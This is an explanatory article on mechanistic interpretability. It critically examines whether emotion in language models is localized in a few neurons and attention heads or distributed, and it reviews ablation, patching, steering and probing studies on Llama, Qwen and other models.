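# Is emotion in language models localized in a few neurons and attention heads or distributed across the network?

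## What could "localized" and "distributed" mean inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how these networks arrive at their predictions, and some have examined what changes inside a model when it reads an angry letter or writes a frightened reply. Their results appear to conflict. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) traced emotional expression to a few neurons and attention heads in each layer, while other researchers have found information about emotion in most neurons and at most depths of the network.

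Whether these findings really contradict each other depends on what "localized" and "distributed" mean, which depends on how the network works and what the experiments measure.

### One token's path through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the easiest way to understand one is to follow a single token through it, as Beckmann and Queloz do in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The model first looks up a vector for the token, a list of several hundred or thousand numbers. At this point the vector holds only what can be known about the token without its context. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, which most papers call the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer,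 the model turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

The running vector is called the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original vector and the output of every earlier layer. The layers use it as a shared channel, and it does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays there for later layers to read, unless a later component cancels it by writing the negative.

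Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At the current token, a head forms a query, a vector that specifies what kind of information would be relevant. It compares the query with a key at each earlier position and copies information from the positions that match well into the current token's residual stream. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, "A scared, winged creature", a head that fetches adjectives brings "scared" and "winged" into the stream at "creature", and verbs such as "fly" or "huddle" become more likely than "stroll" or "debate". The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) contrasts the residual stream, which is one vector that changes from layer to layer, with attention, which consists of point-to-point links. No single vector holds the state of the whole text, and anything a model carries over from an earlier sentence has to come through those links.

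A neuron, by contrast, works on one position at a time. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the output of an MLP block as a sum over its neurons, leaving out some constant terms:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $k_i$ is the pattern to which neuron $i$ responds, $f$ is a nonlinear function, and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. The vector $v_i$ is fixed after training, so neuron $i$ can only add more or less of $v_i$, whatever the input. Newer models compute the activation in a slightly more elaborate way but keep the fixed output vectors, and neuron studies such as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still start from this decomposition. The smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much early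 interpretability work, has about 36,000 such vectors and a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

### Emotion directions

A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions. The field's working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. These directions can overlap slightly, so a model can fit in many more of them than it has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. It makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because a single neuron may help represent dozens or hundreds of unrelated concepts.

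To find a direction for anger, Wang and colleagues gave a small Llama model a description of an everyday event with the instruction to reply in anger. They then ran the same description with instructions for sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each input. If $h_{i,e}$ is the vector for event $i$ under emotion $e$, the first step is

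$$d_{i,e}=h_{i,e}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'}h_{i,e'}$$

The subtraction cancels what the six runs share, mainly the topic. Averaging $d_{i,e}$ over all events, removing any remaining overall mean and rescaling the result to length 1 gives an emotion direction $v_e$ for each layer. The projection score of any activation $h$ is $h\cdot v_e$.

The same subtraction also cancels whatever all six emotions have in common, so it would miss any general state of agitation that accompanies every emotion equally. Wang and colleagues treat the six-emotion average as a neutral baseline and defend the choice by pointing out that the resulting directions change the model's tone. That is good evidence for the directions but weaker evidence that the baseline is neutral.

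There are other ways to find a direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to derive a direction running from negative to positive sentiment. One took the difference between the mean activations for positive and negative adjectives. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the direction from this method and the one from a trained classifier's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 would mean identical directions). The least similar pair of methods had a similarity of 0.73, and similarity with a random direction was below 0.03.

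None of these directions was confined to a few coordinates of the residual stream. That isn't evidence for distribution, because the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The dispute concerns neurons and heads because they are not arbitrary in this way.

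Since the stream is a sum, the projection score is a sum too. A neuron with activation 4 whose fixed vector projects 0.5 onto the anger direction adds 2 to the anger score, and researchers can calculate every other component's contribution the same way. These contributions show which components produced the signal, but not whether later layers use it.

### What the tests can establish

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as an emotion, from a model's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the label, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Beckmann and Queloz note that any network that predicts text well will contain internal variables that correlate with features of whatever produced the text. In an emotion study, if the prompt contains the word "anger", the probe may also be detecting little more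 than that word. The same caution applies to selectivity, the degree to which one neuron's activity separates an emotion from the others.

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, or by deleting only the part that lies along one direction. If the anger then disappears, what they removed was necessary for it, at least on the prompts they tried. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that this method is imprecise, since an activation carries many kinds of information at once and removing it does damage if any of them mattered. The result also depends on what the researchers measure. Some grade the text the model produces, while others check whether the projection score inside the model has fallen. A component could matter a good deal for the score and hardly at all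 for the text.

Activation patching is more selective. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". They run the model on the first prompt and save its activations, then run it on the second and record the normal output. Finally, they rerun the second prompt, replacing one activation with the saved one from the first. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, gives the usual interpretation. If the output shifts towards that of the first prompt, the activation was sufficient to produce that behaviour in the new context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

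The second half of that rule is too strong, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. In the first, a model gives a film a favourable verdict only if heads A and B both carry a favourable signal. Copying A alone from a favourable run into an unfavourable one doesn't change the verdict, even though A is part of the mechanism, because B still carries the unfavourable signal. Copying either head from the unfavourable run into the favourable one does change the verdict, which shows that both heads matter. In the second circuit, either head is enough by itself. Inserting the favourable signal into either head then changes the verdict, but removing it from one head has no effect because the other is still sufficient. Real transformers contain both arrangements, including backup heads that become active when researchers disable the usual ones. Inserting a signal therefore tests sufficiency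 and removing it tests necessity, and neither result implies the other. Ablation only removes signals, so it tends to miss redundant parts.

A part can also be sufficient without performing the whole computation. In another of their invented circuits, a head in the first layer carries "Nobel" forward to "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Patching the neuron alone restores the right answer because its saved activation already reflects the head's output.

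Researchers can also patch a direction instead of a component. Tigges and colleagues swapped only the sentiment part of the residual stream, in one layer of the small open model Pythia-1.4b, between phrases from real film reviews. Swapping along a direction trained for the purpose flipped the model's sentiment prediction in 53.5% of cases, compared with 17.4% for a simple difference of means and 0.6% for a random direction. The difference of means evidently captures some of the sentiment signal but misses much of it, though the team cautions that a trained direction can overfit to its dataset.

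Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it generates text. If the text changes as predicted, the direction is sufficient to cause the change. Starting from a glowing film review, Tigges and colleagues added more and more negative sentiment to GPT-2's first layer, and the continuations grew steadily more negative but stayed coherent. They were still wary of the method because it can push a model into states it never reaches on its own. For example, when researchers at Anthropic fixed a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its natural maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature affects the model's output and doesn't merely correlate with it. That seems right, since later layers do respond to the feature. Patching is better suited to measuring how much the feature does at ordinary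 strength, because the inserted values come from a real run.

### Four questions in one

Asking whether emotion is localized involves at least four questions: how many components produce the emotion signal, at which layers, at which token positions, and how many later processes the signal affects.

Fear could be called either localized or distributed in both of the following hypothetical models, depending on whether the terms describe its sources or its effects. In the first, which has thirty layers, one neuron in layer 5 adds a fear vector at the full stop after a threatening sentence. Later attention heads copy the vector to every following token, where it influences word choice, sentence length and risk estimates. Fear has a single source in this model but wide effects, and a probe would detect it at every layer from the fifth upwards. In the second model, five thousand neurons spread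 across the layers each add a little fear, and the total affects only one neuron near the top, which controls whether the model writes an exclamation mark. Ablating any one of the five thousand changes almost nothing.

Real circuits are also local by one measure and distributed by another. Tigges and colleagues worked out how the smallest GPT-2 completes "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They found a mechanism involving nine of the model's 144 attention heads, spread over the upper six of its twelve layers. The mechanism is local in that it uses few heads, but it spans half the network's depth. They did not test whether the same signal influences anything besides the verdict on the film, and they mostly did not study neurons.

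The number of heads also depends on the threshold for what counts as an effect. The team found six at first and three more when they lowered it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest weighing the size of a circuit against the share of behaviour it recovers, so that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. They also warn against all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy. When many components each contribute a little, such a measure can make one of them look decisive only because it tips the total over a threshold.

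A signal added to the residual stream at one layer usually remains readable at later layers, so probes that succeed at twenty layers may all be detecting a single layer's contribution.

Sentiment can also be localized by token position, which gets less attention than it deserves. In the sentiment work, Pythia-2.8b, a larger relative of the model above, processed short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, then predicted how one of them feels about an invitation. Patching the words that state the preference reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 38%. Patching only the commas after those words reduced it by 37%, which shows that the model had gathered sentiment information at punctuation that has no sentiment of its own. When 22 irrelevant tokens were inserted after each statement of preference, the full stops that closed those statements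 mattered more than the statements themselves. An experiment that looked only at emotional words would have missed about half of the mechanism, and one that looks only at the last token may have a similar gap.

The breadth of later effects is the hardest of the four to establish. Every layer has access to the residual stream, but Beckmann and Queloz report that attention and MLP blocks each interact with a narrow part of it, so a signal available to every layer may be used in only a few places. Researchers have to alter an emotion direction and measure behaviours with no obvious connection to emotional wording, rather than just count neurons.

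### Recognising an emotion and expressing one

The studies also differ in the ability they examine. Recognition means identifying the emotion in a text, as when a model labels a review negative. Expression means producing a reply with an emotional tone. A model can recognize one emotion and express another. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' inputs describes a brainstorming session that led to a successful product launch, and the model is told to reply in anger. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier work, including the sentiment study, examined recognition and did not explain how models produce emotional text.

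Recognising emotion and producing it can overlap inside a model. The sentiment direction came from adjectives in GPT-2's input, and adding it changed the tone of the text GPT-2 generated, so at least one direction serves both purposes. But that direction only runs from negative to positive, and GPT-2 is a small, old model. The neurons and heads used to recognise fear may not be the same ones that produce a fearful reply.

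Expression in this sense is a property of text. An actor can deliver an angry speech while calm, and a model's furious reply likewise doesn't show whether there is any anger behind it. Researchers use probes, ablation, patching and steering to study the information in a model and how it influences later computation and output, but these methods don't provide direct evidence about whether the model feels anything.

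## Does switching off a few neurons and attention heads remove an emotion?

The main evidence for localization comes from Wang and colleagues. They worked mostly with Meta's small open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and repeated much of the work on Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they switched off a few neurons in every layer of the Llama model, its internal emotion signal fell steeply. They did not report whether its replies also became less emotional.

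### How the team found the components

The experiments used SEV (Scenario–Event with Valence), a set of 480 short event descriptions that the team generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. SEV covers eight everyday domains, such as work, health and travel. Each domain has twenty neutral scenarios, and each scenario has a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. In one example, the narrator submits a weekly report, and the manager praises it, notes the milestones or wants it redone. The team told GPT-4o-mini not to use explicit emotion words.

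The Llama model replied to every event six times, each time under an instruction such as "Always reply in anger". GPT-4o-mini judged that 98.85% of the replies had the requested tone, and the team checked its judgments by hand. The test was fairly lenient because GPT-4o-mini was told the target emotion and only had to decide whether the text matched it, so a reply that mixed anger with disgust could have passed as either.

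The successful runs supplied the emotion directions, and the team then ranked every neuron by how much it adds to them. In the notation used earlier, neuron $i$ contributes to emotion $e$ its activation times the projection of its output vector onto the emotion direction:

$$c_{i,e}=m_i\,(v_i\cdot v_e)$$

The team calculated this product at the last token of the prompt and averaged it over all successful runs for that emotion.

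For attention heads, they zeroed one head at a time and measured how far the projection score fell in the same layer. An attention block's output is a sum over its heads, so zeroing one head lowers the projection in that layer by exactly the amount the head had added. The head score is therefore more like the neuron score than they suggest. They present zeroing as a causal test, which they needed because a head's contribution, unlike a neuron's, can't be worked out analytically.

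A neuron can rank high for an emotion without being specific to it. The score uses the neuron's whole activation, not the difference between its activation under anger and under the other five emotions. A neuron that is equally active in all six runs would still rank high for anger if its output vector pointed partly towards anger. Zeroing it would lower the anger score, even though its activity doesn't depend on which emotion the instruction named.

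### What the ablation measured

For the ablation, Wang and colleagues made a second set of 480 events with the same procedure and kept the emotion instructions. They zeroed the top-ranked neurons in every layer at once, but only at the last token, and summed the projection scores across layers. The total dropped sharply when they removed two and then four neurons per layer, but soon levelled off and changed little more up to 128 per layer. Removing between one and eight attention heads per layer produced a similar curve. Removing random units had little effect, averaged over ten draws.

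Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, each with 8,192 neurons and 24 heads. Two to four neurons per layer add up to 56 to 112 of the model's 229,376 neurons, or 0.02% to 0.05%. Even 128 per layer is only 1.6%. There are far fewer heads, so one per layer is already 4% of the total, and eight per layer is a third. "A handful of heads" is therefore accurate for a single layer but misleading for the whole network. The team also chose neurons and heads from every layer, so they are spread over the full depth of the model.

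Part of the neuron result follows from how the team measured it. They ranked neurons by how much each adds to the projection score, then measured how that same score changed without them. If a neuron adds 2 to the anger score, zeroing it lowers the score in that layer by 2, even if the neuron has no effect on the reply. The diminishing returns are also partly due to the team removing the largest contributors first.

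The experiment shows that components contribute very unevenly to these directions in this model. If thousands of neurons had contributed about equally, the score would have fallen in a nearly straight line instead of a steep curve. The experiment also shows that the ranking carries over to new events, and that the remaining components did not make up for the loss, though they could have.

Adding up the layers' scores also counts the same signal more than once, because a neuron's output usually persists into later layers. In the simplest case, where nothing overwrites the signal and the emotion direction is the same everywhere, a neuron that adds 1 in the first of 28 layers adds 28 to the total, while an equally strong neuron in the last layer adds 1. If every layer lost one unit, the first layer's score would fall by 1, the second's by 2 and the last's by 28, so the total would fall by 406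 even though only 28 units were removed. Real layers transform the signal, so the true inflation is smaller. But the team found that emotion directions in the later layers are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities typically above 0.90, so some double counting is hard to avoid. The total therefore gives extra weight to early neurons and is a poor measure of how much of the emotion has been removed. The final layer's score, as a share of its starting value, would have been easier to interpret.

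The random control is also weaker than it looks. Most neurons add almost nothing to any particular direction, so zeroing a few random ones was never likely to lower the score much. The top-ranked neurons tend to be strongly active, and zeroing them probably disturbs the residual stream far more. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses a stricter control. It removes a set of emotion directions from a model's activations and compares the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing random sets of the same dimension, using fifty random controls per model. For each example, it scales down the emotion removal until both changes disturb the activations equally, relative to their original size. A similar control for neurons would show whether the chosen ones matter because of what they write to the residual stream or because of how much they write.

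### Adding the emotion back

To test whether a few neurons or heads are enough to produce an emotion, Wang and colleagues removed the emotion instruction from the prompt. They then shifted each top-ranked neuron's activation by the difference between its value under anger and its average over the six emotions. The anger score rose quickly with the first few neurons per layer and then levelled off, and heads again behaved similarly. The worry about arithmetic applies here too, because shifting neurons chosen for writing along the anger direction will tend to raise the anger score.

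The last stage of the work did involve generated text. The team combined components from all the layers into one "emotion circuit" per emotion. To decide how many to take from each attention block and MLP block, they shifted one block's output at a time slightly along its emotion direction and measured how far the model's final state moved along a reference direction averaged from layers 21 to 25. They took a minimum number of components from every block and more from the more influential ones. With 56 blocks and an average of ten components per block, each circuit has about 560 components.

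Adding the emotion differences to these components, with no emotion instruction in the prompt, produced replies with the intended tone 99.65% of the time. The rate was 91.22% for steering with the emotion directions in layers 11 to 20, and 98.96% for telling the model which emotion to express. Most of the gap between the first two methods comes from surprise, where steering succeeded in only 67.71% of cases, compared with an average of about 96% for the other five emotions.

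This is good evidence that the circuits are sufficient to produce emotional text in Llama-3.2-3B, but weaker evidence that a few components are sufficient. If the budget of 560 components were split evenly between neurons and heads, a circuit would contain 280 neurons, about 0.1% of the total, and 280 heads, or 42% of the total. Writing an emotion signal into nearly half the heads is a broad intervention. The team compared chosen and random components only on the projection score, so it is also unclear how often the same intervention on 560 random components would have changed the tone of the replies.

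In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues describe emotional expression as the product of "distributed internal computation". That description is fair, because their circuit has parts in every layer.

### Separate neurons and shared heads

The circuits for different emotions have few neurons in common (mean overlap 0.056) but share many attention heads (mean overlap 0.454). The team interprets this as a dual architecture, in which each emotion has its own neurons but shares attention pathways with the others.

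Some of the contrast would appear even if the components had been chosen at random. If each emotion's circuit contained ten random heads from a layer of 24, two circuits would share about four. That is an overlap of 0.42 as a share of one circuit's heads, or 0.26 as a share of all the heads in either circuit. By the first measure, the reported 0.454 is hardly above chance. Two random sets of ten neurons out of 8,192 would almost never share any, and their expected overlap is about 0.001. The reported neuron overlap is low but still dozens of times higher than chance, which suggests that emotions share more neurons than the team's reading implies.

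Neurons and attention heads also differ in what they can do. The six emotion directions are defined by their differences from a common average, so no single vector can point towards all of them, and a neuron whose fixed vector pushes towards anger must push away from at least one of the others. The direction a head writes in depends on its input, so the same head could copy "anger" forward in one run and "sadness" in another, and rank high for both.

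However, *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found shared heads in models that process images as well as text. Earlier heads specialised in particular groups of emotions, while later heads served all the emotions studied.

### The word in the instruction

We would also expect shared heads if the heads were simply carrying the instruction forward. The six prompts for an event differed only in one word of the system message, the name of the emotion, so any difference between the six runs at the last token comes from that word.

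This is clearest in the first layer. The last token is the same in all six runs, so its vector can differ between runs only through attention to earlier positions. The vectors at those positions have not yet been through any layer and hold little more than the words themselves. Yet a simple classifier could already separate the team's first-layer emotion directions perfectly, so the "anger direction" in that layer must be mostly a trace of the word "anger".

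Later layers may well turn the word into something like a plan for the tone of the reply. In the raw activations, Wang and colleagues found clusters by emotion only from layer 9 onward. Steering in the middle layers changes the tone of the text, so the directions there affect expression. But they may represent a request for an emotion rather than the emotion itself, since a vector that meant "this reply should be angry" would have the same effect.

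The paper later appeared as a poster at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the summary for general readers, Wang and colleagues write that the input texts contain no emotion words, so any differences in activations can only come from the emotion mechanism. The event descriptions contain no emotion words, but the system message in the prompt names the emotion.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, raises the same problem for the whole field and describes Wang and colleagues' result as "prompted emotion circuits". Keeman's own experiments study how models recognize emotion. Keeman, a clinical psychologist by training, wrote 96 short scenes that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with a man's photograph and a small urn at one of the places. Across six models of between one and nine billion parameters, probes that picked one of eight emotions did only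 1% to 7% worse on these scenes than on texts with emotion words. Probes trained on texts with emotion words also worked on the scenes, though less well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

So when models recognise emotions, emotion words seem to account for only part of what the probes detect. Something similar may be true when models express emotions, but that would need a separate test. One option is to identify the components using instructions that name the emotion, then ablate them while the model writes as a character whose anger is clear only from the story.

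### The results on Qwen

Wang and colleagues report the same pattern on Qwen2.5-7B as on Llama, but their numbers show it less clearly. The table shows how much the total emotion score changed after ablation, averaged over the six emotions.

| Removed per layer | Chosen units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | −143 | −0.3 |
| 4 neurons | −214 | −0.4 |
| 32 neurons | −472 | −3 |
| 128 neurons | −632 | −10 |
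| 512 neurons | −807 | −42 |
| 1 head | −107 | −129 |
| 4 heads | −312 | −210 |
| 8 heads | −512 | −323 |
| 10 heads | −463 | −358 |

The scores keep falling as more neurons are removed. Removing four neurons per layer produced only about a quarter of the fall that came from removing 512. For anger, each doubling from eight neurons per layer upwards lowered the score by roughly another 70 to 100 points. The strongest neurons still have much larger individual effects. The first two per layer lowered the anger score by about 50 points each, compared with about a third of a point each for the last 256. But there are so many weaker neurons that their combined effect is larger than that of the top four. The figures are changes without a starting score, so we can't tell whether a fall of 807 points is most of the signal or a small part of it.

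The results for attention heads are harder to defend. Removing one random head per layer lowered the score more than removing the top-ranked head. Removing ten random heads per layer lowered it about three-quarters as much as removing the ten top-ranked ones. Attention heads clearly matter for the score, perhaps because many of them help carry the instruction to the last token, but the ablation gives little reason to think that a few of them account for most of the effect. The top-ranked heads stood out more in the enhancement test, where adding the emotion difference to one head per layer raised the score by 43 points on average, compared with 1 point for random heads.

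The generated text is a bigger problem. The next table shows how often Qwen's replies had the intended tone on the test events.

| Emotion | Instruction | Steering | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 95.8% | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Sadness | 87.3% | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| Fear | 93.5% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| Disgust | 88.3% | 3.7% | 100.0% |
| Happiness | 90.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Surprise | 94.2% | 92.6% | 94.8% |

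Steering failed almost completely for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. The circuits did better, averaging 66%, but only at twice the strength used on Llama, and they worked much less well than a plain instruction. Their success also depended on how the event turned out. The sadness circuit produced sad replies to 96% of bad outcomes but only 32% of good ones, whereas on Llama the circuits worked almost equally well for both.

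Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions. That could be part of the explanation, but Qwen wrote angry replies 96% of the time when told to, so it doesn't avoid sounding angry in general. Safety training might block the steering but not the instruction, for instance if the model treats a requested tone as harmless role-play. A simpler explanation is that the anger direction captures only part of what the instruction changes inside Qwen, or that the team added the direction at the wrong strength or in the wrong layers.

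The team ranked Qwen's anger neurons by how much they add to a direction that almost never made the model sound angry. Whichever explanation is right, a large fall in the projection onto that direction after ablation is weak evidence that the model's replies would be less angry. The direction might still be necessary for anger without being sufficient, but testing that would require removing it and reading what the model writes.

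### What happens to answers and replies

There is reason to doubt that the ablation would have removed the emotion in Llama, because it altered only the last token of the prompt and left the instruction to reply in anger in place. Once the model began to write, its attention heads could attend to that instruction from every new token. The last token of the prompt does matter, since steering there was enough to set the tone when there was no instruction. But the model may easily replace a signal missing from one position when the source of that signal is still in the text.

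Several studies have examined the model's outputs, though none repeats this experiment. In the vision-language study, altering the emotion-related heads changed the models' performance on emotion tasks, while altering random heads to the same degree had little effect.

Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, also tested heads, in models that label the emotion in a conversation. They used pairs of prompts such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and the same text with "rotten" in place of "delicious". They patched one head at a time from the first run into the second and kept the heads that moved the prediction back towards that of the first run. They then kept only the heads that attend to content words, which left 4 to 20 per model, out of hundreds. Finally, they strengthened each remaining head's attention to the words it already attended to most.

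When Tang and colleagues strengthened the heads in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, its score on a ten-emotion labelling task rose from 52.3 to 59.9 out of 100. Strengthening random heads from the same layers lowered it to 45.6 on average. This control is better than the one for Qwen's heads, and the result is better evidence that a few heads have a special role in handling emotional cues. But Tang and colleagues didn't switch the heads off, so they didn't test whether the model can do the same job without them. They also studied how the model recognizes emotion, not how it expresses it.

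Keeman removed whole attention and MLP blocks, one at a time. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, removing a single attention block cut the accuracy of the model's emotion labels by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on scenes without them. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, removing any single attention or MLP block reduced accuracy by no more than 20% on either kind of text. Removing a block removes all its neurons or heads, so no small group of them within one block can be indispensable for this task in the larger model. Keeman attributes this to redundant pathways in larger models. Removing a few neurons from every layer at once, as Wang and colleagues did, could still do serious damage. But Keeman's finding is a reason for caution about extending their result from a three-billion-parameter model to much larger ones. Studies that mask individual neurons during emotion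 recognition have also often found small or inconsistent effects.

The ablation that comes closest to testing emotional expression is in *The Pain Axis* (2026), which examined directions linked to harm directed at the model itself. Adding the pain direction was enough to make models express distress. The ablation altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so the model could no longer write along that direction at any layer or token. This is much more thorough than zeroing a few neurons at one position.

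Visible changes appeared mainly in Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the smallest instruction-tuned model tested. After the researchers removed two pain directions, it began to treat hostile messages as jokes. When a user accused it of killing animals by existing, it replied that the user seemed to be trying to be funny. The model treated messages as jokes in 26 of 100 replies, compared with none when it was unaltered or when the researchers instead removed a fear direction, a general negative-emotion direction or a random one.

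The effect was specific to pain, but the model seemed to misread hostile messages as less hostile rather than lose an emotion. The lack of change in the other models is harder to interpret because, as *The Pain Axis* points out, removing the direction has no visible effect if a model already keeps pain out of its text. Wang and colleagues' prompts avoid this problem because nearly every reply is openly emotional before the intervention, so any loss would be easy to see.

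## Why does masking emotion neurons often change little?

Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by what they write to the residual stream. Most other studies of emotion neurons rank them by when they are active, mask the ones that seem to respond most to an emotion, and check whether the model can still recognise it. In one case, masking an emotion's neurons cut the model's accuracy on that emotion by more than half, but in others it changed nothing or even raised accuracy. Researchers tend to attribute the weak results to compensation by other components. A simpler explanation is that the model wasn't relying on the masked neurons.

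### The sentiment neuron

The search for emotion neurons goes back to *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network, an older design that updates one state as it processes text, on 82 million Amazon reviews. The state had 4,096 units, and one of them tracked sentiment very closely. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated positive or negative reviews, though some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences. They concluded that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

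Masking emotion neurons often changes little because other units may hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and trained a new classifier on the remaining units. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on the film reviews and rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on a set of single sentences from reviews. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 random units each, and most were more accurate than a classifier that used only the sentiment neuron.

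However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier and left it in the running network. In a recurrent network, each unit's value feeds into the others at the next step, so the other units could have picked up sentiment from that neuron. The experiment shows that many units carried sentiment, but it doesn't show what the network would have written without the neuron. Radford's team had shown that the neuron was sufficient to change the tone of a review, but neither team tested whether it was necessary.

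### Uneven results in two Llama models

In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) masked neurons in two of Meta's models as they ran, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write about 302,000 dialogues, each conveying anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. Three models then labelled the emotion in every dialogue, and the team discarded the 3% whose labels too often disagreed with the intended emotion. They used 95% of the remaining dialogues to find emotion neurons and 5% to test them.

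For each neuron $u$, they calculated $P_{u,e}$, the share of tokens in emotion $e$'s dialogues on which the neuron is active. They then rescaled the six shares to add up to 1 and took the entropy:

$$\hat P_{u,e}=\frac{P_{u,e}}{\sum_{e'}P_{u,e'}},\qquad H_u=-\sum_e \hat P_{u,e}\log_2 \hat P_{u,e}$$

A neuron that is active for only one emotion has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active for all six has the maximum, about 2.58 bits. The team defined emotion neurons as the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

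The counts in the 8B model were 1,882 neurons for anger, 1,629 for fear, 1,598 for disgust, 1,570 for sadness, 1,320 for happiness and 1,070 for surprise. These total 9,069, or about twice 1% of the model's 458,752 neurons, so the average emotion neuron must count towards about two emotions. The overlap between anger and disgust was about 48%.

The models then labelled the emotion in new dialogues. In the 8B model, masking the disgust neurons cut accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. Masking the happiness neurons barely changed accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, masking the disgust neurons barely changed accuracy on disgust, but masking the surprise neurons cut accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%. Surprise had the fewest neurons in both models, so the size of a group is a poor guide to its importance.

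Lee and colleagues also masked the 70B model's surprise neurons in one part of the network at a time. Masking those in the bottom layers lowered accuracy by 4.15%, and masking those in the middle layers lowered it by 10.46%. Masking all the surprise neurons lowered it by 20.75%. These appear to be relative changes, since accuracy in that last case fell from 93.17% to 73.83%, which is 19.3 percentage points, or 20.8% of the starting value. The surprise neurons that affect accuracy are evidently in more than one part of the network.

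The team takes the large drops in accuracy as confirmation that emotion neurons exist, and suggests that overlapping groups of neurons compensated where accuracy held up. They warn that an unchanged score doesn't prove a model has no neurons for that emotion. The warning is fair, but if a drop confirms the theory and compensation explains every case without one, no masking result could count against the theory. Overlap is also an odd explanation, because a neuron in both the anger and disgust groups is masked along with either group, which leaves fewer neurons to compensate.

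The scores are hard to interpret because each covers dialogues with only one emotion. A model that always answered "anger" would score 100% on anger. If masking made the 8B model more likely to answer "anger", its accuracy on anger would rise even if it had become worse at telling anger from disgust. Masking the disgust neurons may also have shifted answers toward "anger", since most of the errors afterward were answers of "anger". The model may have become unable to tell these two similar emotions apart while still detecting that the speakers were hostile.

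Lee and colleagues usefully compared each emotion's neurons with those of the other five emotions. But they don't report masking random neurons, so we can't tell how much of any change would have occurred after masking any set of neurons that size.

### What low entropy selects

The selection rule is a more basic problem. Suppose one neuron is active on three in a million tokens of angry dialogue and on no other tokens. Its entropy is 0, the best possible score. A second neuron is active on 60% of the tokens in angry dialogue and 30% of the tokens for every other emotion. The second neuron is far more likely to affect the model's answer, but its entropy is 2.52 bits, close to the maximum, so the rule rejects it and selects the first.

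Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Language-Specific Neurons* to find neurons specific to French, Chinese and other languages. To avoid selecting neurons that are rarely active, they also required each neuron to exceed an activity threshold in at least one language. In Llama 2 70B, the neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar threshold because inactive neurons can reach low entropy trivially. Lee and colleagues don't mention a threshold, but they may have used one, since the heavy overlap between their groups suggests that the selected neurons weren't all near-silent units that fired for a single emotion.

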